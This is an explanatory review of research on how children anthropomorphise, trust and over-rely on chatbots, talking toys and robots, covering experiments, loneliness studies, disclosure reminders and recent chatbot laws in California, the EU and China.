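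Ozturk and colleagues asked 115 children, aged about 7 to 18, to build trustworthy chatbots at workshops, and the children made 119. The 76 youngest used ToyTalk and are probably the same children that Xiao and colleagues studied. All the children could set four traits from 1 to 3. These included confidence, which controlled whether the chatbot said "The answer is..." or "I'm not sure, but...", and transparency, which controlled how openly it explained its limits.

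| Age of designers | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The two younger groups made their chatbots sound more certain, while the oldest group made theirs more open about the chatbots' limits. Age may not explain the difference, because the groups attended different workshops, one of them online, and had different lessons.

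Unexpectedly, some of the 10- to 13-year-olds considered a chatbot trustworthy if it did what it was designed to do. Ten of their 34 hobby chatbots were designed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One child called both of their own chatbots, including the one designed to be wrong, "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". This is trust in the chatbot's competence, so a child who answers "yes" to "Do you trust it?" in this sense may not believe anything it says.

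Other children did judge a chatbot's good will, which required treating it as someone who could behave well or badly. A teacher reported that a younger child could not trust a chatbot based on a character from a class story because the character had eaten a whole picnic that belonged to other people. An older child thought a chatbot that sounded rude would not seem trustworthy.

The sliders probably influenced what the children thought about. They could set confidence but not privacy, and they could not adjust human-likeness directly. Building a chatbot may also increase trust in it. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 adults adjusted a chatbot's personality while talking to it, and some compared it to a close friend. The group rated their trust in it at 3.85 out of 5, against 3.57 for AI in general beforehand. But nobody used a chatbot without the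 sliders, so the increase might have come from having a pleasant conversation rather than from adjusting the personality.

### When human-likeness adds trust of its own

Reani and colleagues' correlations allow a rough test of whether people who find a chatbot human-like trust its good will more, even when they think it equally competent. Cognitive and affective trust correlated at 0.45. If $H$ is human-likeness, $A$ affective trust and $C$ cognitive trust, the correlation between $H$ and $A$ among people with the same level of $C$ is

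$$r_{HA\cdot C} = \frac{r_{HA} - r_{HC}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HC}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}} = \frac{0.59 - 0.39 \times 0.45}{\sqrt{(1-0.39^2)(1-0.45^2)}} \approx 0.50$$

The same calculation for human-likeness and cognitive trust, with affective trust held constant, gives only 0.17. So human-likeness is linked mainly to trust in the chatbot's good will, and most of its link with trust in competence disappears among people who feel equally warmly about the chatbot. Some of the 0.50 may come from similar questions on the two scales, because a chatbot that seems caring will score well on both.

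Human-likeness also seems to raise trust more when people know little about the agent or the subject. Carter and colleagues cite a study in which novices trusted robots with human-like head movements more than robots without them, until they learned what the robots could do. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, the link between human-likeness and trust was weaker among people who said they knew about finance. Children usually know little about either the agent or the subject, which is a reason to expect larger effects in them than in adults, but the experiments on robots and chatbots have not yet measured this directly.

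Experience can correct a child's trust in a toy's competence, because a child who knows about dinosaurs will notice when the toy gets them wrong. The toy's good will is harder to check, because a child can't tell from correct answers or a friendly tone whether it passes on what it hears. A child who trusts a toy because it seems kind may therefore trust it for much longer than one who trusts it because it seems clever.

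## Does trust become over-reliance?

Trusting a toy harms a child only when the child acts on that trust in a way that goes wrong. People over-rely on an agent if they follow wrong advice, accept an important answer without checking it when checking is easy, or turn to the agent for company in a way that harms something else, such as friendships or sleep.

Trust ratings measure none of these, because how much people trust an agent can differ from how much they rely on it. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to give people wrong advice and see whether they follow it, or track them for long enough to see how a chatbot's companionship harms them.

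### A doll that approved of teasing

In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) gave 40 children aged 4 to 10 bad moral advice. Each child watched five short videos on a tablet and judged whether the behaviour in each was OK or not OK. Two videos were about moral wrongs (teasing or hitting another child) and three about breaking a convention, such as standing up during story time.

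Twelve of the children then played tic-tac-toe with My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that looks and sounds like a toddler. A researcher secretly controlled what it said. Another 14 played with an adult, and 14 had no partner. All the children then answered the questions again, but those with a partner first heard the partner call everything OK.

Children with an adult or doll partner switched from "not OK" to "OK" more often than children without a partner. The adult's influence was statistically significant only for questions about conventions, and the doll's only for the moral questions (P = 0.033).

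The evidence that the doll had a special influence on children's moral judgements is weak. The median child with the doll changed a third of the answers about conventions and none of the moral ones. A few children must have switched on the moral questions, while almost nobody without a partner did. Williams and colleagues also ran six such comparisons, so a P value of 0.033 doesn't count for much. Some children may have been experimenting. Jamie, for example, stared at Cayla after hearing that teasing was OK and disagreed, then chose "OK" for the next three questions.

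In a second test, a researcher gave 31 of the children a box containing a treat, told them not to look and left for five minutes. Meanwhile, the partner, either an adult or a doll, urged them once a minute to open it. Six of the 12 children with the adult opened the box. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, about as long as those who were alone. One child, Casey, told the doll, Cayla, that she was "being very naughty" and moved the box further away from her.

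Eleven children also rated how clever and truthful Cayla was, and their ratings did not correlate with how often they had followed her. With so few children, only a correlation above about 0.6 would have been statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Avery never changed an answer to match Cayla's and told her "No Cayla, that's wrong!", yet he said in the survey that she always told the truth because she was "a very nice doll".

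### Three robots and an easy question

Following a machine doesn't require trusting it either. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but on some trials participants first heard several people secretly working for Asch give the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group on 32% of those trials.

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with three small Nao robots, which gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The 20 adults who sat with the robots did as well as adults who were alone, but another 20 who sat with three people made more mistakes.

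Children aged 7 to 9 were different. The 22 who sat with the robots made more mistakes than the 21 who did the task alone on the 12 trials where the robots were wrong, but not on the six where the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. On those 12 trials, 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. About half would have matched if the children had been guessing between the two wrong lines.

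The published test statistic is consistent with 48 of the children's 65 wrong answers matching the robots'. The 22 children answered 12 trials each, 264 in all, so they repeated the robots' mistake about 18% of the time and answered correctly about 75% of the time. The robots clearly influenced the children, but the children usually trusted what they saw.

The right answer was easy to see, so a child who repeated the robots' wrong answer probably did not believe it. Psychologists call this *normative conformity*, going along with a group to fit in. Vollmer told the science journalist Bruce Bower that children may see a robot as "a social character" rather than a machine, which might explain why they give in to it. That would make anthropomorphism the cause, but the team did not ask the children how they saw the robots. The experimenter also used the robots' names and made eye contact with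 them in every session, so the study could not compare them with robots presented as less human-like.

Vollmer and colleagues note that the children might have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. No children in the study were tested with other children, so we can't tell from it whether robots are more or less persuasive than classmates. Unlike the children in the study, a child alone with a chatbot isn't outnumbered. In Asch's experiments, a single person who disagreed with the group sharply reduced conformity.

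### A game that invites children to check

*Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (Liu, Song and colleagues, October 2026) describes a study closer to how children use chatbots. Twelve children aged 8 to 10 played a biology game in which they read a card of facts, made a judgement and then got a partly wrong suggestion from an AI agent. They could accept the suggestion, question it or look for more evidence.

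All the children got the same suggestion, but the agent's style varied. A partner-like agent used phrases such as "Let's take a look together", and a tool-like agent avoided them. The third agent switched between the two styles. Liu and colleagues assigned four children to each agent and obtained 11 valid sessions, which they describe as follows:

| Agent | Accepted | Sought evidence | Questioned | Made no choice |
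|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner-like | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tool-like | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Switching | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The totals are right, but the tool-like agent has five outcomes for four children, and the switching agent has only two. A session with the switching agent may have been entered in the wrong row. The rest of the paper is consistent. Its table of reasons for questioning the agent correctly lists five children, and its average ratings fit three groups of four.

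Only one child accepted the suggestion, and all four children with the friendliest agent challenged it. This shows at least that children of this age do not always believe a friendly machine. Three of the five who questioned the agent could identify the mistaken concept, and one pointed to evidence in the game.

Four children are too few to show that a friendly style makes children more critical. Even if half of all children would accept the partner-like agent's suggestion, all four would still decline it one time in 16. The overall acceptance rate is also very uncertain, since one acceptance in 11 sessions means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 41%.

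The game also made it unusually easy to doubt the suggestion. The children had just read the relevant facts and committed to an answer, and two of the three options were ways of not accepting the suggestion, so a child choosing at random would have accepted it only a third of the time. An ordinary chatbot has no button for questioning it, and a child who asks it something usually doesn't know the answer.

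It isn't clear that the children noticed the difference in style. They rated the partner-like agent 3.00 for being like a partner and the tool-like agent 2.75, a gap that one child could create by changing one rating by one point. They also gave both agents the same average trust rating, 3.25, although they responded to them differently.

The switching agent was meant to respond to over-reliance as it happened. After each exchange, the program calculated a score $S_t$ from the child's words, choice, behaviour and response time, and combined it with the previous total:

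$$T_t = \lambda\,T_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,S_t$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the past, so one odd reply doesn't change the agent's style. When $T_t$ suggested over-reliance, the agent gave more evidence and explanation. When it suggested that the child was losing interest, the agent became friendlier. Liu and colleagues call $T_t$ a trust score, but it measures what the child does, so a bored child who accepts everything to finish sooner would score as very trusting.

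### More reliance or worse reliance

An agent that persuades people to follow its advice more often isn't necessarily doing harm, because much of the advice may be correct. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting correct advice. How often people agree with an AI doesn't measure appropriate reliance, since someone who always agrees will do well whenever the AI does.

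Two rates are needed, the share of right advice that people follow ($a$) and the share of wrong advice that they follow ($w$). If a proportion $p$ of the advice is right, people respond appropriately in this proportion of cases:

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-w)$$

If $a$ and $w$ rise together, people are relying on the agent more, but if only $w$ rises, they are relying on it worse.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, and others also saw a verdict for each kind of data and an explanation.

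| | Verdict only | Fuller advice |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Responded appropriately (AI right 75% of the time) | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| The same, if the AI were right 25% of the time | 49.8% | 45.9% |

With the fuller advice, the proportion of appropriate responses rose by about five points, but people were hardly better at telling when the AI was right. They had become more willing to follow it whether it was right or wrong. The last row applies the formula to a less accurate AI, assuming that people would follow it at the same rates, and there the fuller advice does harm. Human-like cues could have the same effect, so an experiment on them has to include wrong answers and report the results for those separately.

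Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, did this with 199 adults and a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1. Each person answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot's answer appeared automatically and was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. (For the biodiversity question, the right answer was Colombia and the wrong one Venezuela.)

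Half the design varied the chatbot's style. Some people got a neutral chatbot, while others got a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web with a button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one, so warmth seems to make reliance worse as well as more common. Yazan and colleagues think people were probably less certain in these cases and so more easily influenced by the friendly tone. If so, warmth could be riskiest for children, who often ask about things they are unsure of.

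Whether people checked the answers depended mostly on the person, not on warmth. Some people checked every answer, even when they could have relied on the chatbot, and others never checked. People who trusted chatbots less tended to check more. However, the study measured this trust after the six questions, so the results don't show how much trust discouraged checking and how much finding mistakes reduced trust.

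People who checked the chatbot's answers with another AI source tended to be more accurate, but people who checked with ordinary web search did not. One reason may be that the researchers had chosen each wrong answer because it was the most common misleading one in search results. People who searched could therefore find the chatbot's mistake repeated and take this as confirmation.

Two choices in the design could have hidden some over-reliance. To remove careless participants, Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished the survey in under five minutes, but these may also have been the most over-reliant people. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7, against 5.66 for the warm one, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

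### Three weeks with a companion

A companion chatbot that never gives a wrong answer can still be a problem if people come to need it or neglect their friends for it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21.

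The two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, in the health of their social lives or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot group wished for company more on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who replied were still using Replika, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players who were still playing.

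This evidence is reassuring but limited. With about 78 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a ten-minute daily activity. The participants also used Replika because the researchers paid them to, and people who download a companion app because they want a companion might find it harder to stop.

Guingrich and Graziano measured how much people in the chatbot group anthropomorphised Replika, using 22 items that included seven of the Godspeed word pairs. People who had wanted company more on day 1 anthropomorphised Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), but people who were lonelier on day 1 did not (0.03). Those who anthropomorphised Replika more also said that it had affected their social lives more (0.52).

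To see how far anthropomorphism accounted for the link between wanting company and feeling an effect, the researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which splits a link into a direct part and a part that runs through a third variable. A one-unit increase in the wish for company went with an increase of 0.54 in anthropomorphism, and a one-unit increase in anthropomorphism went with an increase of 0.30 in reported social impact. The part that runs through anthropomorphism is the product of the two:

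$$\underbrace{0.29}_{\text{total}} \approx \underbrace{0.54 \times 0.30}_{\text{through anthropomorphism}} + \underbrace{0.13}_{\text{direct}}$$

Guingrich and Graziano estimate that about 57% of a correlation between people's answers is mediated by anthropomorphism. This doesn't mean that anthropomorphism caused 57% of the chatbot's social effects, since the trial found no overall effect. The estimate is also imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the indirect part runs from 0.03 to 0.33.

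The score for reported impact measured how far an answer was from neutral, so "very helpful" and "very harmful" scored the same, and a high score did not necessarily mean harm. When the researchers took direction into account, people who anthropomorphised Replika more said it had helped their relationships more, with correlations that rose from 0.61 on day 7 to 0.71 on day 21. Yet anthropomorphism was unrelated to scores on a separate 18-item questionnaire about social health. The benefits may have been too small or too specific for that questionnaire to detect, or people who liked Replika may have rated its influence generously.

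Some word-game players anthropomorphised the games, and those who did so more also reported more social impact, with a coefficient of 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Seeing a crossword as human-like seems unlikely to change a person's friendships, so this is some evidence that some people rate generously on both measures. A trial could test the effect of anthropomorphism directly by randomly giving people a more or a less human-like companion, which Guingrich and Graziano did not do.

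### Which comes first, the chatbot or the loneliness?

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran the largest recent survey of young people's companionship with AI, questioning about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

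Most of them still had human friends, since about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Opinions of AI companions varied widely between countries. Among people who had one, almost half of Australians but only 12% of Poles rated the relationship as high quality.

The researchers say that their findings can't determine whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives or whether something else explains the link. Suppose that a survey of 1,000 teenagers finds 300 who use AI as a friend, of whom 120 (40%) are lonely, and 700 who don't, of whom 210 (30%) are lonely. There are two simple ways to arrive at these numbers:

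- The chatbot has no effect on anyone. There were 330 lonely teenagers to begin with, and 36% of them turned to AI, compared with 27% of the others.
- Loneliness has no effect on who uses AI. The 300 users started with the same 30% rate as everyone else, or 90 lonely teenagers, and the chatbot made another 30 lonely.

The survey results would look the same in both cases, and also if a third factor, such as moving to a new town, made teenagers lonely and left them with more time for a chatbot. One possible factor is the lack of a trusted adult outside the family. The Gallup researchers found that young people without one were more likely to have none of the kinds of friendship the survey covered.

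Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers check whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness among people who were equally lonely at the start, and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use among people who initially used chatbots equally. Both can be true, in which case the two reinforce each other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months in this way. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) sums up the study's answer on whether chatbots relieve loneliness as "a pretty clear no". The study also recorded major life events, which matters because a divorce or bereavement between surveys could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

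Random assignment deals with such events better, since they should be about equally common in both groups. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (an estimated effect of −0.10, P = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16, P = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

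So AI use can probably cause some loneliness, at least in heavy users. But the participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up for two weeks may want to believe it did them good. That could affect their answers about loneliness more than their reports of how many people they had met.

Human-likeness may have had little to do with it, because 84% of participants said they used AI mostly for productivity. In their written answers, they described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. A child who asks a chatbot about fractions instead of asking a grandfather may lose a conversation in the same way, even if the child thinks of the chatbot as a calculator.

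## Do reminders, parents or lessons about AI change the effect?

Children might depend less on chatbots if somebody told them plainly that a chatbot has no feelings, sat beside them while they used it, or taught them how it works. But any of these could change how human-like a chatbot seems without changing how much a child likes it, trusts it or acts on what it says. For example, the adolescents who read the transparent chatbot's denial of feelings found it less human-like than the relational one but still liked it fairly well.

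### Telling children what a robot lacks

In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which made small talk, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a fairy tale and danced. An experimenter sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times. For half the children, she explained that Nao lacked human abilities such as thinking, having emotions and understanding others. After the fairy tale, for example, she said that somebody had put the story into Nao's computer beforehand. For the other half, she made equally long remarks about the topic, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales. Nao said the same things to both groups.

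| Rating (1–5 unless stated) | Heard about the topic | Heard what Nao lacks | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, from Severson and Lemm's questions | 3.53 | 1.60 | 3.0 |
| Human-likeness, adapted from Godspeed | 3.53 | 2.22 | 2.1 |
| Animacy | 2.95 | 1.79 | 1.3 |
| Similarity to the child | 2.74 | 1.89 | 1.2 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.6 |
| Human (1) or machine (9) | 5.03 | 6.00 | 0.6 |
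| Feeling of being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 0.4 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.2 |

All the differences except the one in closeness were statistically significant. The drops of two or three standard deviations are very large, and probably arose partly because children remembered what they had just been told. If an adult has just explained that Nao has no emotions, a child who is asked whether it has any knows which answer the adults expect. Van Straten and colleagues acknowledge that the first set of questions closely matched the explanations, and they added the Godspeed version as a check. It asked children to place Nao somewhere between a human and a machine, and the explanations moved their answers by only about one point out of nine.

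Trust fell by less than half a point and stayed high. Ratings also varied much more among the children who heard the explanations (a standard deviation of 0.94, against 0.53), so some may have lost a good deal of trust and others none. The trust questions were about honesty and good intentions, and it is sensible to rate something without intentions lower on these, so the drop doesn't show that the children became wary of what Nao said.

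The researchers chose a human speaker partly because children were likely to believe her more than the robot. They also saw a paradox in having the robot explain this itself, since a robot that explains that it has no self-awareness appears to have some. *Transparent robots* (2023) reports an experiment in which the robot did the explaining. It told some of the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, that it was a machine and lacked human psychological abilities. These children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less than the others did.

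The two results on closeness don't necessarily conflict. The children in the earlier study who heard the explanations rated their closeness to Nao slightly lower, by 0.2 standard deviations. If that was the true effect, an experiment with 144 children would detect it only about one time in five. It is also possible that a robot's own denial of feelings puts a child off more than an adult's explanation does.

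According to a mediation analysis in the 2023 study, the robot's admissions lowered closeness and trust because they made children anthropomorphise it less. A third experiment casts doubt on this explanation. Van Straten, Peter and Kühne let some of 168 children aged 7 to 10 see that a person was controlling Nao remotely. These children saw the robot as less independent and less human-like, but they felt as close to it and trusted it as much as children who did not know about the operator. In half the sessions the robot also described itself, which made children see it as less similar to themselves but changed neither closeness nor trust.

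So a robot can seem less human-like to children without losing their affection or trust. Perhaps the kind of human-likeness matters. Learning that somebody else is controlling Nao makes it seem less independent, while hearing that it has no emotions makes it seem unable to like the child back, which is more central to friendship.

In all three experiments, each child met the robot once and then rated it. The experiments did not test whether children who knew what Nao lacked would tell it fewer secrets or reject more of its wrong answers, so they can't show that this knowledge makes children safer.

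### The dispute over repeated reminders

These children were probably learning something new about Nao. But a regular user learns nothing new when a chatbot states every few hours that it isn't human. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders could do harm. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning.

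Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are based on the assumption that people get attached to it because they forget what it is. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because it is a machine and won't judge them. Confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder might strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken.

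They also worry that reminders can cause distress. People who get emotional support from a chatbot can be sad that it isn't human, and a reminder may make an isolated person feel more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in the most extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they refer to the final message of one young person who died. A single case can't show that reminders play a part in such deaths.

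The point about knowledge is the strongest, and it fits the evidence on children. Almost none of the Scottish pupils surveyed about smart speakers classed them as human, but many thought the speakers had or might have feelings. The other two points are harder to reconcile with it. If users already know that the chatbot is a machine, it isn't obvious why a reminder should make them confide more or feel worse. A reminder could do this by bringing to mind something they know but were not thinking about, but then it might also help some people keep their distance. Only an experiment could show which effect is more common, and the opinion paper did not include one.

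Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do less harm in conversations that are not very emotional. They want research on when a chatbot should send reminders and when it should pause them. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want to know which wording works best and how reminders affect emotional dependence.

In an article for the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich, Gökçe Şahin suggests explicit disclaimers for young children because they so readily see minds in objects. The disclaimers would use language suited to children to remind them "on a reasonable basis" that they are talking to a tool. Şahin draws on Kurian's work for this suggestion and refers readers to Laestadius and Campos-Castillo for the opposing view.

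The two positions are mostly about different people. Şahin is concerned with young children who are still forming their idea of the agent, and the experiments with Nao suggest that information can change that idea, at least between the ages of 7 and 10. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are concerned with users who chose a chatbot for company, which nobody in the Nao experiments had done. A six-year-old with a talking toy and a lonely sixteen-year-old with a companion app may well need different treatment, but both might get the same notice.

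The worst harm will be difficult to rule out. If reminders caused a crisis in one isolated user in 5,000, a trial that sent them to 500 such users would have about a 90% chance of including no such crisis, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the reminders were harmless.

Some people would want disclosure even if it didn't reduce attachment. The University of Amsterdam (2021) describes scholars who argue on ethical grounds that robots should not give a false impression of what they are, especially to children. That argument supports telling children the truth clearly once and answering honestly whenever they ask, but it doesn't require a notice every few hours.

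### A parent in the room

Parents can correct a child's misunderstanding as it arises, which a notice can't do. *Young Children's Anthropomorphism of an AI-Powered Conversational Agent* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, final version June 2026), the study of Fluffo, the animated red panda, is one of the few to have put a parent, a child and a chatbot together. The 2025 preprint describes the method in detail.

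Each of the 23 children first met Fluffo with a parent, and parent and child then spent five minutes drawing a picture to base a story on. The researchers fitted the child with a cap that uses near-infrared light to measure oxygen in the blood near the surface of the brain, which shows which areas are working harder. The child told the story to Fluffo alone and to the parent alone, for up to ten minutes each and in an order that varied between children, and then to both together. Afterwards, a researcher asked about the child's mood and favourite session, and about what Fluffo and the parent could see, feel, imagine and know.

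The parent scored reliably higher than Fluffo on every ability. On a 0-to-5 scale, the gap was 1.29 points for feeling, 0.95 for perceiving, 0.86 for imagining and 0.41 for knowing. The differences between these gaps were not quite significant (P = 0.065), so they may be due to chance.

These ratings can't show whether a parent's presence makes a child anthropomorphise less. The researchers asked about Fluffo only once, after all three sessions, so they have no separate scores for a child alone with Fluffo and the same child with Fluffo and a parent.

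The evidence about parents comes from brain recordings. When children were alone with Fluffo, those who credited it with more perception had more activity in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region used for thinking about other minds (correlation 0.68). When a parent was also there, the link reversed (−0.66). When children were with the parent but without Fluffo, the ratings and the activity were unrelated. Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who believes Fluffo perceives things tries harder to guess what it is thinking, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining odd replies and smoothing over mistakes.

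There are other possible explanations. As the researchers say, the session with both always came last, so the children may have simply got used to Fluffo. The two correlations may also be one finding rather than two. The preprint states that the researchers measured activity in each session relative to the child's average over all three. If $b$ stands for activity above or below that average, then for each child

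$$b_{\text{Fluffo}} + b_{\text{parent}} + b_{\text{both}} \approx 0$$

A child with high activity in one session must have low activity in at least one of the others. Activity with the parent alone was unrelated to the ratings, so a positive correlation between activity and ratings in the session with Fluffo alone nearly guarantees a negative one of similar size in the session with both. The figures would look the same whether the parent calmed the children's brains or Fluffo excited some children more when they were alone with it.

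Kim and colleagues also found that children with more of this activity when alone with Fluffo tended to say at the end that they were more scared (a correlation of 0.59). But the average answer was 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4. The published average and spread are possible only if, of the 22 children who replied, one answered 4, three answered 2 and eighteen answered 1, so the correlation could depend on the one child who answered 4.

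Having a parent there did not make the children talk more with Fluffo. If the preprint's figures are per second, children and parents exchanged about seven turns a minute on their own, but fewer than two a minute with Fluffo, whether or not the parent was there. Fluffo was slow partly because a researcher read each reply before the system spoke it. Even so, eight of 19 children liked the session with Fluffo alone best, seven preferred the one with both Fluffo and the parent, and four the one with only the parent. Ten of 20 wanted both next time, so the children didn't seem to mind a parent joining in.

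The study supports few firm conclusions. With brain data from only 18 children, a correlation of 0.68 could plausibly reflect a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. The researchers compared four brain regions with four sets of ratings, and only one of the 16 combinations stood out. All the children were white, 19 of the 23 parents who answered the questionnaire had at least a bachelor's degree, and only two children had used a chatbot before. The researchers did not test a less human-like agent.

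The experiment with Nao may be a better guide to what a parent can achieve. The experimenter sat beside the children and explained 14 times in 12 minutes what the robot lacked, and the children's ratings changed a great deal. In the Fluffo study, researchers asked parents to help with the story but not to explain the machine. A parent who sits nearby and plays along may have no such effect, and could even make Fluffo seem more like a person by talking to it as one. However, few parents would give 14 explanations in one conversation, and researchers have not yet tested whether one or two would be enough.

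### Lessons about how the machine works

Many adults expect children who know how an AI works to see it as a machine. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2025 bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, he argued that adolescents need to learn what AI is, how it works and how to judge its output.

Several attempts to show children how robots work did little to change how the children saw them. Van Straten and colleagues summarise three. Sherry Turkle and her colleagues explained a robot's technology to children who had just played with it, and let them control it, but the children still felt it was a companion. In another study, children watched somebody program a robot and heard how it worked, but still thought it had feelings and free will. In the third, researchers introduced a robot to some children as a machine and to others as a friend, and both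 groups judged its mental abilities about equally.

Van Straten and colleagues attribute this to children seeing no contradiction between having a mind and being built by humans. A child can therefore learn about a robot's motors and programs and still think it is happy. To change that belief, an adult has to address it directly, as the experimenter did when she told children that Nao has no emotions. However, this comparison is between separate studies that used different robots and questions. The remote-control experiment also shows that learning how a robot works can sometimes make it seem less human-like.

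Lessons may even make an agent seem friendlier. After the Alexa programming workshops, participants saw agents as more like friends. Time spent with agents could explain this, and so could pride, since people tend to like what they have made. Children may also find a device less strange, and be less wary of it, once they understand it. Even if a predictable machine seems less human, people won't necessarily like it less.

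None of this is evidence against teaching children about AI. A child who learns that a language model can confidently give a wrong answer may check more answers and still like the chatbot just as much, which would be a good outcome. Friendliness ratings taken before and after a lesson can't show whether children check more answers. To test that, researchers could teach one class how language models produce text, another what they lack, and a third something unrelated. A few weeks later, they could give all three classes a chatbot that is sometimes wrong and count how often pupils follow its mistakes.

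Parents may need lessons too. In the storytelling study, 12 of the 23 parents had used a chatbot, half of them less than once a month. Şahin recommends AI training for parents and teachers so that they can supervise children better.

### What the law requires

Legislators have relied mainly on disclosure rules and have recently added limits on use. The European Union now requires AI providers to make clear when people are talking to a machine, according to News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?*

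California's SB 243, a 2025 law, is more specific. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by showing human-like features and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), a company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial whenever a reasonable person might take it for a human, and always when the company knows the user is a minor. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, the company must also notify these minors at least every three hours during continuing conversations, suggesting a break and reminding them that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded at the time that an earlier version would have sent these reminders to users of every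 age.

The robot experiments suggest that the required wording will have a weak effect on anthropomorphism. It tells children what the chatbot is, which most of them already know, but not that it has no feelings and cannot care about them. Ratings of Nao fell most among the children who were told this sort of thing about the robot. The three-hour reminder will also reach few children. The sessions with Nao and Fluffo lasted about ten minutes, and a child who chats for half an hour after school would see the first disclosure but probably never the later notice. Those who do see it will be the heaviest users, and they may include the isolated young people whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. The suggestion to take a break has somewhat better support, from the trial in which adults who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely.

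On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, which goes beyond disclosure and was supported by OpenAI. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources, and makes companies alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The storytelling study doesn't bear on these alerts, because receiving a message during an emergency is very different from helping a child with a story about a drawing.

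China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services regulate human-like interaction itself. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They apply to services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users. The People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026) adds that these services must not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also lists safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly people.

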